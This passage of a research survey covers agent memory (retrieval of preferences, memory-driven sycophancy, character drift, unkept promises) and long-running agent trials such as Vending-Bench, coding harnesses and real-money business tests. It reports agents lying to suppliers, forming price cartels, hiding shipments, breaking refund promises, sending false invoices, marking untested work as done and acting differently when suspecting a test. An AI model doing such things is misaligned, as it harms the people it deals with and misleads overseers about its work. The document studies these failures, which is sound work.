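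An agent may store a preference but fail to retrieve it when it is needed. In one case from Li and colleagues, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only file memory showed it to the agent when it next had to decide whether to contact the user. In a larger sample of decisions, the agent could see a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases with file memory and in 7 of 334 with the three search systems. The search systems probably did worse because a request about a meeting resembles records of old meetings more than it resembles a complaint about reminders.

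An agent may also see a preference and fail to act on it. When Li and colleagues told agents the right setting, the agents nearly always selected it, but their replies didn't always follow it. The problem was worst for five settings, including terse answers and hidden reasoning. For these five, telling agents the setting raised correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that a model judged to follow the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Better storage or search would not fix this, because the model's default behavior overrides a preference it has just selected.

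A preference can go out of date. In the benchmark, for example, a user might want to approve every message after an agent sends one too early. The old preference comes up in three sessions before such an event and the new one in two sessions after it, so the memory store contains evidence for both. Even with file memory, agents were right both before and after a change only about a quarter of the time.

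A current preference can also be wrong for the situation. In a personal session, one user asked the agent to deal with one task at a time, and file memory recorded this as a general rule. When the same user wanted several work topics organised together, three of the four models still applied the rule in all three repeats of the test.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolated this last failure with 1,227 pairs of situations. Within a pair, the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation the user has plenty of credit, and in the other only enough for the self-serve urn. The preference was always in the model's context, so errors could not come from storage or search.

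When models chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, they got both right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. For example, Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that recommended the urn's coffee, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

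The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because a written reply had more conditions to meet and even implicit reliance on the preference counted as using it. Even with stricter instructions, GPT-6 Astra, which made this mistake least often, still used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%. A note that the librarian likes short answers could lead the agent to leave out a warning that a change will delete members' records.

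### Whether people prefer replies that use memory

Simulated users apply fixed preferences, so they reward an agent for following those preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people instead compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one reply with access to the person's memories and one without.

| Instruction for using memories | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | No preference |
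|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People showed no clear preference for replies that used memory under the first two instructions, but they more often preferred the reply without it when the model used memories as much as possible. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory substantially changed the reply, so the figures do not apply to ordinary conversations, where it may change little. People's judgements were also unstable. Ten participants who repeated their comparisons three days later chose the same side 68% of the time.

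Automatic judges favoured the replies with memory much more often than the participants did. Benchmarks that rely on such judges may therefore overstate how much people value being remembered.

### Memory and agreement with the user

An assistant that remembers a user's opinions may start to treat them as facts. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. In an ordinary chat, the model is usually agreeing with something the user has just said. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a memory system can bring an old belief back into the context without the user repeating it.

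Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science or a doubtful moral rule. They then asked the model a related question, either alone, with the whole conversation, or with what a memory system had extracted from that conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had first answered correctly on its own.

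| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The whole conversation contained the same misconception but did far less harm, so remembering the user's view can't be the full explanation. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the effect to extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. If the librarian insists that the law requires a three-day limit and the agent explains that it does not, the store may keep only "the limit is a legal requirement".

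Results from varied conversations support this account. With Mem0, models gave in on 43.7% of moral questions when the assistant had supported the user's view and on 42.1% when it had argued against that view. The figure fell to 6.9% when the user then accepted the correction. The assistant's disagreement alone therefore hardly changed the memory, which did change when the user changed position.

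Having Mem0 process the assistant's replies as well lowered the rate from 41.0% to 20.3%, and replacing extraction with a summary of both sides of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. Neither change reduced scores on a test of factual recall. The first change preserved the content of the assistant's replies but relabelled them as the user's, so the store often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. Simply warning the model that memories may be opinions lowered the rate to 26.5%, which suggests that models also treat the notes too readily as fact.

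These conversations were artificial, and each misconception was directly relevant to the question that followed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. They gave models either the conversations or a memory profile based on them, asked for personal advice, and had another model judge whether each reply suggested that the person seeking advice had done anything wrong.

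Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. They did not significantly change it for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves and, to a lesser extent, when given artificial conversations unrelated to the user. Some of the effect of memory can therefore come from having any long conversation in the context.

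An agent that learns from its user can also spread the user's mistaken beliefs. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, the claim becomes harder to control and the agent reuses it in unrelated areas. The librarian's mistake about the law could become a rule the agent applies to meeting-room reservations.

### The assistant's own opinions, character and promises

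Evidence on the second question is thinner, and much of it comes from single conversations. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. Without memory, a new session would start without the text that caused the shift, so the model would probably return to its usual views. A memory store could carry the shift into later sessions, but the experiment did not test this.

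A model's manner can also change during a long job. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions and found that even leading models drifted from their usual way of responding. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), regularly refreshing a character's stored description kept its style and knowledge more consistent over 100 turns than giving the description once at the start and keeping the full history. Refreshing also reduced personality drift for three of four models in a role-playing game where other players pressed and accused the characters. This kind of memory describes the assistant's character rather than the user, and it was tested within one conversation.

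Other researchers repeat questions in separate sessions. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks a model 52 questions about itself, ten times each, and measures how stable the answers are. *PICon* (2026) asks characters basic personal questions, then resets the conversation and asks again. Average consistency ranged from 0.31 for one system to 0.92 for another. Both remove the earlier conversation, so they test stability without memory and can't show whether memory would help.

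*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a closer test by showing 19 older models their own earlier answers and counting how often they changed their decision. The rate ranged from 1% to 85%. Whether an assistant sticks to an opinion recorded in its memory may therefore depend on the model. A low rate doesn't by itself show good judgement, because changing a poor answer can be reasonable.

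An assistant may also make promises it cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* tested models on 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Without tools, the four small models made an impossible promise or falsely reported an action in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, since it usually explained what it could not do. It also judged the replies, including its own, and tended to count too many failures. Correcting for this would still leave the small models' rate at 31.5% or higher.

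When the small models had a scheduling tool, they made 7.6% of the promises that needed it without calling it. The agent that promised to ask before sending emails might similarly write nothing down. But each test covers a single exchange, so it shows whether the agent made a promise it could keep, not whether it would keep the promise next week. The paper cites two benchmarks of delayed intentions, but these assume that the agent is still running when it is time to act. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) also tests commitments, but they are ones the benchmark defines rather than promises the assistant chose to make.

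None of these experiments tests whether an opinion, a refusal or a feasible promise from one session holds in a later one, with and without memory. For refusals, such a test would have a user repeat the refused request after the memory store has recorded only that the user wants it. Models might well refuse again without relying on memory, since norms from training mostly survived compaction in Chen's tests.

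Some recent work studies the assistant's own past as a separate topic. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, distinguishes memories about the user from memories about the agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) concerns identity changes in persistent agents and cites a bug report that Claude Code did not restore a user's custom standing prompt when resuming a session. An agent could lose its assigned character this way even if it remembered the user perfectly.

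### A file on the user or a steadier character

Current evidence suggests that memory helps an assistant retain information about its user, but the assistant often fails to use that information in the decisions it should affect. There is little evidence that memory makes the assistant's character more consistent. The memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested could weaken the assistant's position, because they kept the user's beliefs but often lost the assistant's reasons for disagreeing.

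This is partly because of what designers choose to store. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) notes that memory in companion assistants is often about the user, and argues that a lasting character needs a separate memory of its own life. If the two are mixed, the assistant could leak one user's private details to others. The paper also warns that old memories can make a character more consistent but less able to change.

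A separate record would at least let the library agent look up on Thursday what it said on Monday. The record might include "I advised a longer limit because some members can only come at weekends" and "I promised to ask before sending real emails". The agent should keep the promise until the librarian says it no longer applies, but drop the advice if she shows that nobody needs the extra time.

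## Long simulations and reports from working agents

Most of the experiments so far give an agent a task that it can finish within a few hours. Running a shop has no set end, and building a large program can take days. Companies have tried agents on both kinds of job, in simulations and with real money. These trials reveal failures that short tests miss, but they rarely show which part of the system caused them.

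### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and tells a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each decision is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens.

The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it has three kinds of external memory: a scratchpad, a store of named entries, and a database it can search by meaning. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model did five runs, and one person did the task once. The table shows some of the results.

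| Player | Average score | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and lost $24 of its starting money to fees.

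The breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error. The agents could have solved the problem by checking again later, but they rarely did.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered later prompts to continue with statements such as "The business is dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini typed out its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then worked out from the date on an old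 email that its goods had arrived and started selling again.

These runs look like self-conditioning, since each message added to the mistaken text the model was continuing. But Backlund and Petersson did not edit the histories, so they can't show that the earlier messages caused the later ones.

### More context and worse results

Backlund and Petersson also varied how much history they gave GPT-4o mini, which did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 10,000. They ran each setting five times, and the model is now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. But it fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a short context window can help by removing old mistakes.

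GPT-4o mini used the memory tools about equally often in all three settings, although an agent that sees less of its history should need its notes more. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back, though the writing itself may have helped it reason. The person used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers. No agent ran without the memory tools, so the study can't show how much they helped.

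Backlund and Petersson conclude that a full context window does not explain the breakdowns. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the agent's history reached its limit and the day its sales stopped. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its history was full, and without it the correlation is about 0.81. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the limit, when old messages had begun to drop out of view. Some models may have failed because they lost information, which better notes could have prevented. But losing old messages did not stop every model, since Sonnet kept selling for 51 days past the limit.

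### Vending-Bench 2

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and its score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

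According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. They also find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. The best models therefore mostly no longer collapse as models did in 2025, and their scores now depend more on business skill. They still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the best model's score in September 2026.

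An agent can now score low without losing track of its job. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came only 12th, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected throughout that it was taking a test and even recalled details from the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

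### Steady agents that deceive

Later models differed from earlier ones in both how much money they made and how they made it. The table combines scores from single-player runs with behavior that Andon Labs described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of that behavior comes from a competitive version in which several agents run vending machines at the same location.

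| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
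| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Forgetting does not explain these lies. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but failed to get, and the new supplier matched that price.

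An agent can therefore pursue one goal for a year, keep good track of its stock and still deceive people throughout. In its notes, Grok 4.7 set a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and rereading such a note can make a model's misconduct more consistent. But higher profit did not always go with deception, since the model with the highest score was also the honest one.

Agents also broke promises that they could still see. Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in one competitive game and soon sold below it. Breaking a price-fixing deal is good for customers, but it is still inconsistent. Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, having promised a customer a $3.50 refund, noted that it hadn't sent the money, changed its mind several times about whether to send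 it, and then moved on to the next day's delivery. A reminder might help an agent that forgets a promise, but this agent could already see the promise it had made.

It is unclear how far this conduct would carry over to real customers. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation. A model may behave worse than it would in a real shop if it thinks nobody can be harmed, or better if it thinks its conduct is being examined.

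### Agents that build software over many sessions

Most reports of long coding projects come from developers, who want to build a program, not measure the model. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), engineers divided the work between two agents with different prompts.

The first session only prepares the project. An "initializer" agent turns the user's request into a list of features, often more than 200, all marked as not yet passing. It also creates a progress file and a script that starts the program and runs basic tests. In every later session, a coding agent works on one feature at a time and leaves a clear record for the next session.

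*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* connects this design to two failures. A later session would see how much already existed and declare the whole project finished, or an agent would mark a feature complete without trying it as a user would. Like any to-do list, the feature list makes it harder to declare the project finished too early. It does less to prevent the second failure, because the agent that builds a feature also decides when to mark it as passing.

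Programs built with this scaffold often looked impressive but had bugs that appeared in use. An engineer at Anthropic later built a version with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through it in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. The evaluator then grades the result against several criteria, and the stage fails if any score is below a fixed threshold.

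The engineer used a separate evaluator because agents tended to approve their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer read its logs and rewrote its prompt over several rounds before its grades seemed reasonable. This was still easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

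In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a tool for making video games, once alone and once with the three-agent scaffold. The version it built alone looked fine, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's planner wrote a specification with 16 features, and the engineer could play the resulting game, although a wall blocked one level. The scaffold run cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer did not report how the single agent would have done with the same budget, for example by restarting whenever the game didn't work.

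With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check it only at the end of each building round. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. Without the planner, the generator still started building too soon and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator had become unnecessary for easier projects, but in the music program it found a record button that switched on and off without recording any sound. The button made an unfinished feature look complete, which a to-do list would not have caught.

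### Agents with real money

Testing agents in real businesses avoids the doubt about simulated customers, but agents have done poorly in these tests. Andon Labs had Gemini 3.1 Pro run a café in Stockholm, where it posted jobs, interviewed candidates and hired staff. It ordered too much stock, told a customer who claimed a 99% discount how to get the staff to apply it, and lost about $6,000 in under three months. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, but Petersson pointed out that Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its opening, so the two models faced different conditions.

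Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done, and the company cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Most had in effect stopped working without declaring the job finished.

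In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models invent and run their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, email, a browser and the ability to start other agents to help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Seventy-seven hours is very little time for a new business to make a profit. In a test this short, an agent that does very little can beat one that keeps trying, so profit is a poor measure of persistence.

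### The length of task agents can complete

These losses contrast with rapid progress on tasks that have clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon for public models reaches up to 27 hours of skilled human work on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the horizon at about a working week and reports that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

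The trend is more certain than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates from benchmark scores and METR's trend are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found internally.

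METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended, and that agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide the problems between them. Running a simulated vending machine for a year falls somewhere between a series of separate short tasks and one long task, because each order is simple but depends on earlier stock and deals.

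The horizon also doesn't show how consistent an agent is on a given task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why these reports can't separate the scaffold from the model

METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, but the horizons then describe each model together with its scaffold. If a newer model comes with better compaction or a better to-do list, the trend in horizons includes that improvement.

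Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, gives every model the same notes and reminders. This makes the models easier to compare, but it can't show what the notes contribute. Comparing its results with the first version's from 2025 doesn't help, because the rules, scoring, tools and models all changed.

In working businesses, developers usually change whatever they think will help. IntuitionLabs describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a real shop. The second phase changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles, so its results can't be credited to any one of them. Anthropic's coding engineer came closer to an ablation. The engineer first cut back the scaffold all at once, which gave worse results and didn't show which parts had mattered, and then removed one part at a time. But the report gives no success rates over repeated builds, the engineer judged the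 results personally, and a new model was introduced partway through.

Selective reporting is also a problem. Developers are more likely to write about a project that worked, especially when they sell the model that built it, and testers have a reason to put the strangest failures in their headlines. Neither kind of report shows how often an agent succeeds or fails. The vending simulations have less of this problem because their reported results are averages over every run.

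Petersson calls the difficulty with real businesses the "N=1 problem", since nobody can run the same café twice. Andon Labs is trying to solve it by turning moments from real businesses into repeatable tests. Gemini, working as a radio presenter, had played a Nazi-era marching song that a listener requested, so the company replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Replaying such a moment with the same model, with and without its notes, would isolate the notes' effect on that decision.
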